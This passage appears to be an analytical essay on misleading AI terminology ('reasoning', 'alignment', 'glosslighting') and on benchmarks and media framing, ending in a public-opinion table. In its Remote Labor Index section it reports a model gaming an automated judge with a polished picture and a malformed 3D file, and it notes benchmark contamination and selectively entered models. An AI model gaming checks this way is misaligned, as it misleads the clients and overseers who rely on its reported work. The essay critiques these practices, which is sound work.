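A model given the school problem about the baker's rolls can answer "18" at once, or it can first write that 4 times 12 is 48 and that 48 minus 30 is 18. In a widely cited paper, Jason Wei and colleagues called these written steps a "chain of thought" and found that prompting a model to produce them improved its answers. They defined the chain as "intermediate natural language reasoning steps" that lead to the final output. This definition uses the word "reasoning", which it ought to explain. Without that word, the definition refers to text that the model writes before its answer.

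Ordinary readers infer much more. They may assume that the machine reached its answer through the written steps, that the conclusion follows from those steps, and that a machine that reasons well about bread rolls will also reason well about a lease.

Here LaCroix and colleagues do find both senses in a single text. Wei and colleagues say they leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but their title is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. This is hardly deceptive, since anyone who opens the paper can read the caveat, but far more people read titles than caveats. The developers of GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 later used the word without the caveat. They credited chains of thought with better "reasoning capabilities", by which, according to LaCroix and colleagues, they meant higher benchmark scores. The Chinese model Qwen3 has a setting that makes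 it write more before it answers, called "enable_thinking", which is the kind of name McDermott criticised.

A company gains if customers trust an answer because they can see the working. Suppose a model gives a bank's loan officer a list of reasons for refusing an applicant. If the model produced the refusal in some other way, the list misleads the officer, the applicant and any auditor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that anthropomorphic terms have led even experts to overestimate AI systems and pursue questionable lines of research.

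The same overview favours "computations" as a substitute, because it reminds readers that the process is mechanical. A few years ago, that word might have left out little of importance. But AI models have since proved open mathematical conjectures, and computers have checked the proofs. The checking program accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a lucky last line would not be enough. An open conjecture also has no published solution for a model to reproduce. If a student produced such a proof, nobody would hesitate to call it reasoning. "Computations" leaves out the most important fact about the proof, that its argument is valid.

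Bender suggests another explanation for claims of reasoning, which is that the system models which words tend to follow which, and the people testing it read reasoning into the result. That could well explain a benchmark score. It doesn't explain a checked proof well, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone reads it. Bender could still reply that a process that isn't reasoning can produce a valid proof. She would then be disputing what goes on inside the machine, or what "reasoning" means, but no longer what the machine can do.

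The proofs don't help the loan officer much, because they don't show that the reasons on the screen produced the refusal, and no program checks a lending decision line by line. A mathematician can still use "reasoning" to describe a checked proof, but "the model's written explanation" would be a better label on the loan officer's screen, since an officer who reads it may ask whether the explanation is true.

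### "Alignment"

In one common method of aligning a model, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. In this technical sense, an aligned model is one whose answers match the preferences of its developer or of the people who compared the answers.

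To an ordinary reader, "aligned AI" suggests a machine that shares human values, but the term doesn't specify whose. For example, a chatbot that talks people into loans they can't repay may be well aligned with the lender.

This case differs from the previous two because experts also use the broad sense. The works that LaCroix and colleagues cite for this sense include books by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the writer Brian Christian, who are explicitly concerned with human values. The technical methods are attempts to reach that goal, much as a doctor lowers blood pressure for the sake of health. The gap between the methods and the goal is mostly one of construct validity, and it misleads people when someone reports success on the measure as success at the goal. A company might tell a parliamentary committee that its model is aligned and then, after the model gives a teenager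 dangerous advice about dieting, explain that "alignment" refers to its raters' preferences. A transcript with both statements would be good evidence of glosslighting. LaCroix and colleagues say that the gap "allows" developers to suggest ethical assurance while limiting their commitments, which is a claim that developers have the opportunity to do this.

The company in this example would gain a reputation for ethics just by using a training method. Researchers may also be more likely to win safety grants if they use a grand word. But the public benefits too, because a company that promises alignment with human values gives its critics a much higher standard to hold it to than if it promised only to match its raters' preferences.

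LaCroix and colleagues point out that programmers of older, rule-based systems would have called misalignment a bug, and they suggest that "software bug or design defect" may be simpler. The word "defect" helps anyone seeking compensation because it points to a manufacturer. "Bug" is less suitable because it usually means a departure from what the programmer specified. If raters like flattery, a model that flatters its users is doing what its training rewarded, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct. One could write in a test report that raters preferred the model's answers in 80% of comparisons. That is exact, but it leaves out whether the raters were right, so a law that adopted this wording would miss the point of "alignment". It seems sensible to keep "alignment" for the aim and to describe results in the narrower terms.

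### The critics' own words

LaCroix and colleagues accept that science needs metaphors, and give the example of "reward", which researchers on animal learning, computing and the brain have all used productively. But they argue that the audience has changed, because until the 1990s human-like language for computers circulated largely among experts who knew its limits. In fact, the public encountered plenty of this language decades earlier. Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* for a popular audience in 1949, and Simon once built a mail-order kit that its sellers called a "genuine brain machine". LaCroix and colleagues quote a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected its new computer to "be conscious of its existence". "Giant brain" later died out, and "memory" stopped seeming strange, as Simon expected "artificial intelligence" would. That is some reason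 for patience with new words, but they can still mislead people in the meantime, including those who trust a chatbot's medical advice.

LaCroix and colleagues' charge of manipulation is also open to doubt. They call glosslighting "a form of epistemic manipulation", meaning interference with what people know, but say it can be unintentional. Most people assume that a manipulator wants something from them. LaCroix and colleagues reply that philosophers and psychologists generally agree that gaslighting need not be conscious. They also argue that whoever introduced the word could have coined a neutral one, and that anyone who keeps using it after repeated misunderstandings shows "wilful disregard". This describes negligence well, since negligence doesn't require intent to harm. A critic needs evidence that the misreading was predictable and a better word was available to show negligence, but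 manipulation in the usual sense requires evidence that the speaker meant to exploit the misreading, such as an internal memo.

"Glosslighting" itself does badly under this procedure. Its technical definition requires no intent, but the word is built from "gaslighting", which most people associate with deliberate cruelty. Even Nerlich, a sympathetic expert, takes it that way, describing on Making Science Public a speaker who "knows both meanings and exploits the gap". Simon Fraser University quotes Nicholas Vincent, who co-wrote a separate study that also uses the word, as saying that "the language of AI is intentionally confusing". A critic can therefore make a serious accusation and, when a company asks for proof, fall back on a milder one. "Foreseeably misleading wording" would be less accusatory, but it would also lose the useful idea that a speaker can retreat to a milder meaning.

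Terms that make AI sound less impressive are frames too. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a model that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Most readers will imagine a bird repeating what it has heard, which is a poor guide to a system that proves new theorems. Bender calls the phrase a "recharacterization" that undermines Sam Altman's claims about OpenAI's chatbot. Altman's 2022 reply, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", offers no more evidence than the original phrase. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that common arguments against attributing mental states to language models tend to beg the question, which is what McDermott said of UNDERSTAND. It defends a modest alternative, that one may attribute a mental state to a model if this requires no heavy metaphysical assumptions. An example might be saying that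 a model knows the capital of France, without implying that it experiences anything.

Even a "literal description" can favor one side of an open question. According to the entry for "introspection" in the table by LaCroix and colleagues, a model does not access its own internal states and only produces text that resembles a description of them. But their article also reports a test for introspection. A model passes if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot work out, even with access to the first model's training data. Whether any model passes is a question for experiments, but the table's entry rules this out by definition. McDermott's term G0034 is fairer because it leaves the question open.

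In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, published in November 2026, two of the same authors, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), argue that angry talk about "AI" treats it as one thing, just as the industry's promotion does. The term can refer to a technique, a product, a field of research, a set of data centres or an imaginary future machine, and speakers move between these meanings without noticing. The posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix write that when opponents attack all of this as a single powerful force, they confirm the companies' account of what they have built. They also lose good arguments. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Opponents who distinguish between kinds of AI can answer that the programs most useful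 for climate research are mostly far smaller than the language models for which companies are building the data centres.

Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they say that policies to govern "AI" must fail if the term covers no unified class of technologies. Traffic law works even though it covers vehicles as different as bicycles and lorries. Sinha draws the opposite conclusion from the term's lack of unity, citing the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who treats privacy as a cluster of related protections with no single essence. Luccioni and LaCroix's own term for hostility to AI, "moral panic", is also open to misreading. They define it as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, but they call the underlying anxieties "genuine and justified" and list strained power grids, pollution and lost work among the causes. A reader who sees only the phrase will conclude that the protesters are hysterical,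 and a company whose neighbours are protesting against its gas turbines would have reason to quote it.

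## How to examine a metric used for AI

Numbers need the same scrutiny as words. Many apparent disputes about the technology are about what to count. A reader who meets a metric in a company announcement or a news report can ask five questions, in this order: what does it count, who chose it, what do people say it shows, what does it leave out, and what happens once people make it a target?

### What it counts

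Reports on how much AI helps programmers differ enormously, even when they rely on the same research. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared their output. The tools included autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The estimates for developers who adopted all three kinds were as follows.

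| What one counts | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A company selling such tools could truthfully advertise a 17-fold increase, and a sceptic could just as truthfully say that releases rose by 30%. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, compared the 30% with a rise of up to 180% in coding activity, measured in commits. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) cited 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, the figures for agents that work alongside the developer. Its headline overstates the case, since developers who release 20% more software are more productive by that measure.

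The gains shrink between writing code and releasing a product because people still have to review the code and decide when the product is ready. If a team's reviewers can check ten changes a day, a tool that raises the number written from ten to fifty adds little until the team hires more reviewers or automates the checking. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and later human effort, which means that neither is a good substitute for the other.

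They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not, so by that measure there was no gain. They can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. Their data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, so a bank that halved the time it takes to update its own systems would not show up.

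None of these counts suits every purpose. A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know about pull requests, while a finance minister forecasting growth needs a measure closer to use. The choice between models also depends on the purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's model of that name, at its highest setting, first of 74 models for intelligence, 72nd of 73 for speed and last of 73 for cost. The model took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. A mathematician who has been stuck on a problem for a year might accept that time and price, but the model would be too slow for a hospital switchboard.

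### Who chose it, and with what weights

Rankings often combine several counts, and someone has to decide how much each is worth. Suppose system A scores 90 on mathematics and 40 on care tasks, such as advising a woman whose father has dementia and refuses to wash. System B scores 70 on mathematics and 80 on care. If mathematics has weight w and care has the remaining 1 − w, then

A = 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

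B = 70w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 10w

A ranks first only if 40 + 50w is greater than 80 − 10w, which means w must be more than two-thirds. With equal weights, B wins by 75 to 65. Often nobody chooses the weight openly. A company that averages five tests, four of them in mathematics, gives mathematics a weight of 80%, and A then leads by 80 to 72.

It therefore helps to know which tests companies report. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 prominent developers mentioned when announcing new models in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four are Chinese. The data cover 139 model releases and 231 benchmarks, and come from press releases and company blogs because Baack and colleagues wanted to know what developers advertise to the public.

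For 63.2% of the benchmarks, only one developer reported a result, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Baack and colleagues conclude that announcements allow very limited comparison between models. The 63.2% does not establish this by itself. If ten developers all reported one shared test and each added its own, only one developer would report each of the other ten tests, but readers could still compare every model on the shared one. Better evidence is that even the most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of AIME (an American mathematics contest for school pupils), appeared in only 46.8% of releases. Two releases picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time.

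AI companies don't agree on which numbers define progress. This is consistent with critics' suspicion that companies pick flattering numbers, but it weakens the claim that a few numbers now define progress.

They come closer to agreeing on the subject. Baack and colleagues list ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks under mathematics, and four of those ten test nothing else. They give the share of mathematics as 41.7% because many tests carry more than one label. The count should probably be nine, since the ten include GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions that, by their own breakdown, covers only chemistry, physics and biology.

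Companies also write many of the tests. Of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025 and reported by Western developers, industry's share was 64.5% and academia's was 27.9%. Baack and colleagues describe industry's larger share as a growing trend, and they may be right, but all their data come from announcements made in a single year. The older tests in the sample are the ones still in use, so academia's larger share of them may only mean that academic tests last longer. The percentages also count authors rather than benchmarks, so a test with hundreds of contributors affects them far more than a test with five.

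For 36 benchmarks, a developer that had helped create the test also reported its own model's score on it. OpenAI reported scores on ten that it had created itself. This doesn't prove bias, since a company with a new kind of product may have to write the first test for it, but readers should at least be able to find out when a developer helped create the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a case in which they could not. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's results on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the organisation that built the test, had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the model came out. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

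Branford and Kraft see a wider problem of power. High scores bring a laboratory downloads, citations and trust, and as competitive models become more expensive to build, these rewards go increasingly to laboratories with industry money. Branford and Kraft apply the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which ordinary, individually defensible actions together cause a harm nobody intended. For example, a university group that studies a problem no popular test covers may go unnoticed and lose its next grant, even though every editor and funder acted reasonably.

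This could well happen, but their evidence is mostly individual cases. A shared test can also help outsiders. A small, unknown laboratory can use it to show in an afternoon that its model matches a famous one, instead of having to rely on a reputation it doesn't have.

### What people say it shows

Developers often give the same test different labels. LiveCodeBench consists of programming tasks, and its creators say it evaluates "code capabilities", but only 53.7% of releases presented it as a test of coding. Baack and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had listed it under reasoning, and that xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Only one of the three researchers assigned the benchmarks to categories, though the others reviewed the choices, so another team might have categorized some benchmarks differently. That matters little here, since anyone can compare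 the companies' labels with each other.

Tests of what Baack and colleagues call "general knowledge application" have the vaguest labels. They were the second most popular kind of test, and 74.5% of releases reported at least one of the top five: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMU, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues read the articles that introduced these five and found that all of them distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. Two of the five rely on questions that a person can't answer by searching the internet. That is a poor sign of reasoning, because a question may only require knowing an obscure fact. For example, the name of a village postman in 1931 may be impossible to look up, but anyone who knew him could give it without reasoning.

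Some of these articles present high scores as progress towards artificial general intelligence. MMMU and MMLU-Pro are meant to help track progress towards "Expert AGI", a level at which a system matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The phrase comes from a framework that doesn't settle who counts as a skilled adult or how many tasks are enough. A company that reports a higher MMMU score can therefore suggest that it is approaching general intelligence without making a claim that anyone could check.

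Baack and colleagues are less convincing about Humanity's Last Exam. Its name does invite grand conclusions, and its creators first considered calling it "Humanity's Last Stand". But they also wrote that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or 'artificial general intelligence'". Baack and colleagues treat this disclaimer as another sign that talk of general intelligence shaped the test. If both a claim and its denial count as evidence, it is hard to see what the creators could have written to counter that interpretation.

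Raji and colleagues made the underlying criticism in 2021. They wrote about ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, which researchers treated as measures of vision and language understanding in general. They compared such tests to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms, such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, follow no system, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. In their view, the tests are also unsystematic, because their creators used whatever tasks were easily available and had no theory of the ability they meant to measure.

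They aimed their criticism mainly at researchers. The study of the 2025 announcements shows that companies use similarly broad tests to advertise products, though it can't show what readers concluded from them. Models have since proved open conjectures, and those proofs are better evidence of mathematical ability than any school contest score, but they don't make the contest a better test of anything else.

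A test can also contain wrong answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after this review. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that criticism has little effect on a test's popularity. Developers clearly kept using the exam, but about half of the year remained after the review, so the figure doesn't rule out that the review slowed the growth in use.

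### What it leaves out

Across the five general knowledge tests, 30.4% of the questions concern science, 18.8% the humanities and social sciences combined, 7.3% law, and 3.1% art and design. Over a third of the science questions are mathematical. All of GPQA Diamond's questions are in the natural sciences. A reader who sees a high score for "general knowledge" would probably not guess that the tests cover subjects so unevenly.

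Baack and colleagues also report that none of the 231 benchmarks deals with bias, potential harms or safety. But the study deliberately excluded model cards, the technical documents that accompany a model, and developers usually publish such results there. The finding therefore concerns what companies advertise. They may test for bias but think the results won't attract customers.

An omission in a metric can affect research as well as publicity. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks determine which ideas survive long enough to prove useful. Its main example is the neural network, the technology behind today's AI. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival method called the support vector machine did better on the benchmarks then in use, and most researchers turned to it. Neural networks overtook it only after faster chips and larger datasets arrived,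 so a researcher who judged the two methods by their scores in 2000 would reasonably have abandoned the better one.

Benchmarks can also help a new approach gain acceptance. Neural networks won over the field in 2012 by doing extremely well on one, ImageNet. Without a common test, their supporters might have gone on arguing for years. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that neural methods eventually proved themselves on benchmarks in machine translation too. They don't want to abolish benchmarks, but they want funders and conferences to protect some work that can't yet compete on scores.

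Safety scores raise more concern than mathematics scores. The answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong whoever marks it, but people have to work out together what counts as a safe or well-aligned system. A safety score is therefore based on somebody's answer to a question that is still open. For example, a test might reward a model for refusing to discuss suicide, although a counsellor would regard some of those refusals as harmful.

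### What happens once people aim at it

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. Unlike value capture, this can happen without anyone losing sight of what they originally wanted.

The crudest way to raise a score is to train a model on the test questions. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many tests. Developers can also write practice problems that closely resemble the test. Branford and Kraft report suspicions that some have done so for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. A company can also be selective about which models it enters. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used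 different models for different benchmarks. If so, a customer who downloaded one model would not have received the announced combination of abilities.

Even if nobody cheats, a fixed test wears out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of this. The power of a question to tell leading AI systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have prepared for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. Two strong models will both get a question from the times tables right, and both may fail a problem that is far too hard, so neither question shows which model is better. As c rises, more of the questions become too easy. Complete leakage, z = 1, makes a question worthless however hard it is.

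Someone therefore has to keep writing harder questions, which takes increasingly scarce experts. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls this supply gains influence over the public account of AI progress. The formula follows from their assumptions and doesn't test them, and their evidence about the experts comes from micro1, a platform that would benefit if developers spent more on expert labour. But the turnover they describe is real, since 71.9% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were no more than about three years old.

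A measure can stay useful after it becomes a target, though people sometimes cite Goodhart's law as if any target were bound to fail. A pupil who practises for an arithmetic exam usually gets better at arithmetic, and the exam becomes misleading only if the marks rise faster than the skill. One can check for this with new questions of the same kind. The organisers of AIME, a mathematics contest, write new problems every year, so a model that did well on the 2024 problems and badly on the 2025 ones would raise the suspicion that its 2024 score overstated its skill. This check can't show whether contest mathematics was worth aiming at.

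### Tests of real work

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the tests have improved. Baack and colleagues found that as 2025 went on, developers' announcements included fewer results for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and more for agents that plan and use software. Other researchers have gone further and tested models on work that people were paid to do.

The best-known example is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each project includes the instructions and files the freelancer received, along with the finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and trained human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept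 its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private to prevent leaks.

In October 2025 the best agent passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By mid-2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed about 38, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise came from a better setup, in which the Center gave the models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise drafts. That seems fair, since a freelancer has software and time too, but the 15.8% rate measures a model together with its tools.

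This answers much of the criticism about validity. A contest score supports a claim about useful work only through a long chain of assumptions, whereas the index tests almost exactly what it claims to measure. It is also hard to dismiss as marketing, because when it appeared, the industry's best products failed 97.5% of the time.

It also shows how much the results depend on who does the marking. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent adjusted to agree with them about older models. The agent passed far too much of the newer models' work, including 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when people passed 6.3%. In one project, a client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude and malformed 3D model. This is an example of Goodhart's law. A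 judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem, which AI agents still did poorly. The automated judge did put the models in nearly the right order, so it would have been good enough for a ranking but not for a forecast about jobs.

A score of 15.8% on the index doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical labour or contact with other people, as well as work whose results take time to appear. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Its jobs are self-contained and come with written instructions, whereas many office workers spend much of the week working out what needs to be done. The index also measures only whether a client would accept the work, and the app marketplaces show that people may never use what developers finish.

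None of this answers the objection about economic value that Vallor raised against OpenAI's charter. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) similarly object, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, that definitions based on economic value reduce social and scientific questions to money. The index is itself about paid work, and one of its additional measures, "dollars earned", weights each project by its price. An agent that finished five $200 jobs would have five times the automation rate of one that finished a single $10,000 job, but a tenth of the dollars earned.

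It would be unfair to blame Mazeika and colleagues for this. They set out to measure automation, and an illustrator deciding whether to retrain needs such a number. The objection applies to people who treat the index as a measure of how good AI is, or of what it is for. The better the index predicts paid work, the easier it is to accept as the measure that matters. If it were the only test, system B's score of 80 on care tasks would count for nothing, because the index excludes work that depends on talking to the person, such as advising the woman about her father.

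## How to check whether company language has spread

A misleading word or score in a company's announcements does limited harm unless other people adopt it, and critics argue that journalists, officials and the public do. To check this, researchers need dated texts from each group, a consistent way to recognise a frame in them, and evidence about who used it first, but few studies have all three.

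### Collecting and counting texts

Suppose a researcher suspects that companies have taught people to call AI programs "coworkers". She could gather company announcements, newspaper articles, parliamentary speeches and ordinary people's descriptions of AI from the same five years, and track the share of texts in each set that use the word. Raw counts would mislead her because people write more about AI than they used to. If the word appeared in 50 of 1,000 newspaper articles on AI in the first year and in 100 of 4,000 in the last, the number of articles using it would have doubled, but their share would have fallen from 5% to 2.5%.

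She also needs to record whether the writer attributes the word to the company. A reporter who writes that a company "describes the program as a coworker" has repeated the company's word, while one who writes that a bank "has 200 AI coworkers" has adopted it.

Adding newspapers to a collection can make it look as if language has changed. *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 7,000 articles about AI from four Chilean newspapers, published between 2008 and 2023. Its database covered El Mercurio, a conservative paper of record, for the whole period, but the other three, including a financial daily, only from December 2019. If business language became more common in the collection after 2019, the addition of the financial daily might be the whole explanation. Comparing El Mercurio's later articles only with its own earlier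 ones would avoid this problem.

### Recognising a frame

A computer can count a word like "superintelligence", but a person has to read the sentence to tell whether it contains a frame. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied how often news writing humanises AI. According to News From The States, they were surprised to find that it typically didn't. In context, even "learns" did not always present the technology as a person, so just counting human-sounding verbs would have overstated how much of the language was anthropomorphic.

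Metaphors are even harder to check for, because researchers have often made up their categories as they read. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that this makes the results subjective and difficult to compare, and proposes a fixed list instead. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from a database into themes, checked the themes against 82 earlier studies, and arrived at 49 frames, including journey, war and building. A fixed list also helps to detect narrowing, because it shows which frames a set of texts lacks, which a researcher who derives the categories from those texts is unlikely to notice.

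Two people should then code the same texts separately, and the researcher should report how well they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance. Suppose two coders look for the race frame in 100 articles. Each finds it in ten articles, only five of which are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100, but in 85 of those neither coder found the frame. They disagree on the other ten, and would have disagreed on about 18 if each had picked ten articles at random, so alpha is a little under 0.45.

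For *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students practised together and then coded 208 American newspaper articles on 40 variables. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.80. This shows that the students applied the coding rules consistently, but they could have done so even if the rules were bad.

### Who used it first

Even if companies used a phrase before newspapers did, both may have taken it from another source, such as science fiction. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, three decades before OpenAI existed, and people in recent American and British surveys still mention it when they describe AI. An executive who warns of machines escaping human control and a voter who fears the same thing may both have got the idea from the film.

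Valderrama and colleagues cite 1995 research by the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, who found that reporters covered science as a race and as a series of breakthroughs. A headline about the AI race may therefore come more from an old newsroom habit than from a company's press office. *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a collection of studies, likewise attributes hype partly to journalism's own norms and partly to the industry's rhetoric.

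The best evidence of copying comes from odd phrases, such as "stochastic parrot", because two people rarely invent the same one. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, mentions that this phrase spread from academic papers to public debate. It came from the industry's critics, so companies are not the only ones whose language spreads. The survey also lists how metaphors travel among the questions still worth studying.

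### What studies of the press have found

Journalists who cover AI tend to follow the industry's lead and often repeat what they hear about the technology without questioning it, the media scholar Nielsen (2024) writes in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*. Part of the evidence comes from the Reuters Institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate*, which covered eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice academia's share, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

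That gives companies a lot of influence over what journalists write about. It is weaker evidence that journalists adopt the companies' language, because two-thirds of the sources came from elsewhere and a reporter can cover a product launch sceptically.

Vicsek and colleagues come closer to testing whether sources affect an article's message. They studied articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Of the 52 articles that cited only people invested in the product under discussion, 71% stressed the benefits of AI, compared with 12% of the 41 that cited no such people. The topic probably explains some of this gap, because a reporter covering a new medical scanner will call its makers, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. The gap therefore doesn't establish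 that the sources changed the reporters' minds.

Reporters could also disagree with their sources. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% at The New York Times still stressed the costs, compared with 7% at The Wall Street Journal. In the Times articles, this was often because the journalists added their own criticism. Grand promises were rare in all three papers and usually took up a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and the few articles that used them tended to criticise them. OpenAI had made "artificial general intelligence" the central term of its charter about four years earlier. The newspapers may have adopted the term since, as coverage surged in 2023, but a study of that later period would need these articles as its baseline.

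Findings from other countries are also mixed. In Chile, Valderrama and colleagues found that American technology companies were highly visible and that critical issues received little attention, though more over time. A company's visibility is a poor measure of its influence on language, because a story about a lawsuit against Google also mentions Google. The study also found little coverage of the Chilean state's own use of AI, a more interesting omission because citizens can't debate a government program they have never heard of. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), a study of English and Spanish news, identified six main narratives, including one about technology as business and others about surveillance and the politics of data.

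The critics' best evidence from the press is João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes how all three papers reported struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and treated its future course as uncertain but its impact as unavoidable. A reader could follow a lively argument about what AI should become and see little discussion of whether people might refuse it. Entman saw the same pattern in coverage before the Gulf War.

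Magalhães concludes that journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" and should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. He may be right that the coverage served those interests, but that doesn't show where the journalists got the idea that AI is inevitable. Some may have heard it from executives, and others may have watched their own children start using ChatGPT for homework. A comparison with early coverage of the internet could show whether newspapers describe every successful technology as inevitable.

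### What the public says

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" in their own words. The researchers recruited 12,933 people, about a thousand in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and obtained 11,790 usable metaphors. A program sorted the answers by meaning into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief.

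Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI seem. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as anthropomorphic. The share of such metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The average warmth of the metaphors, meaning how friendly and trustworthy they made AI sound, rose by 41%, while how competent they made it sound fell by 8%. The 41% rise may be small in absolute terms, because warmth is scored from −1 to 1, and a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 on that scale would be an increase of 40%.

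Some of this fits the idea that people are adopting company language. "Assistant" became more common and "computer" less so, and companies do sell their products as assistants. But "friend" and "teacher" also became more common, and people who have spent a year asking a chatbot for advice have their own reasons to compare it to a person. The fall in perceived competence doesn't fit well, since companies were promoting each new model as more capable than the last. The brain metaphor is also much older than today's companies, as the 1949 book about giant brains shows. Because the answers end in August 2024, they can't show whether people have adopted more recent industry terms.

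Stone is also the lead author of *UK Compass* (2026), a report on British public opinion. In late 2025, 2,911 adults said how they would explain AI to a friend, and 2,758 of their answers were usable. The researchers applied Stone's list to these answers and to a smaller collection of statements by politicians, executives, officials, campaigners and academics, whom they call elites.

| Frame | Public | Elites |
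|---|---|---|
| Body (a brain or mind) | 23.8% | 5% |
| Machine | 21.9% | 8% |
| Journey | 2.3% | about 19% |
| Race | almost none | about 6% |
| Power | 7.5% | none |

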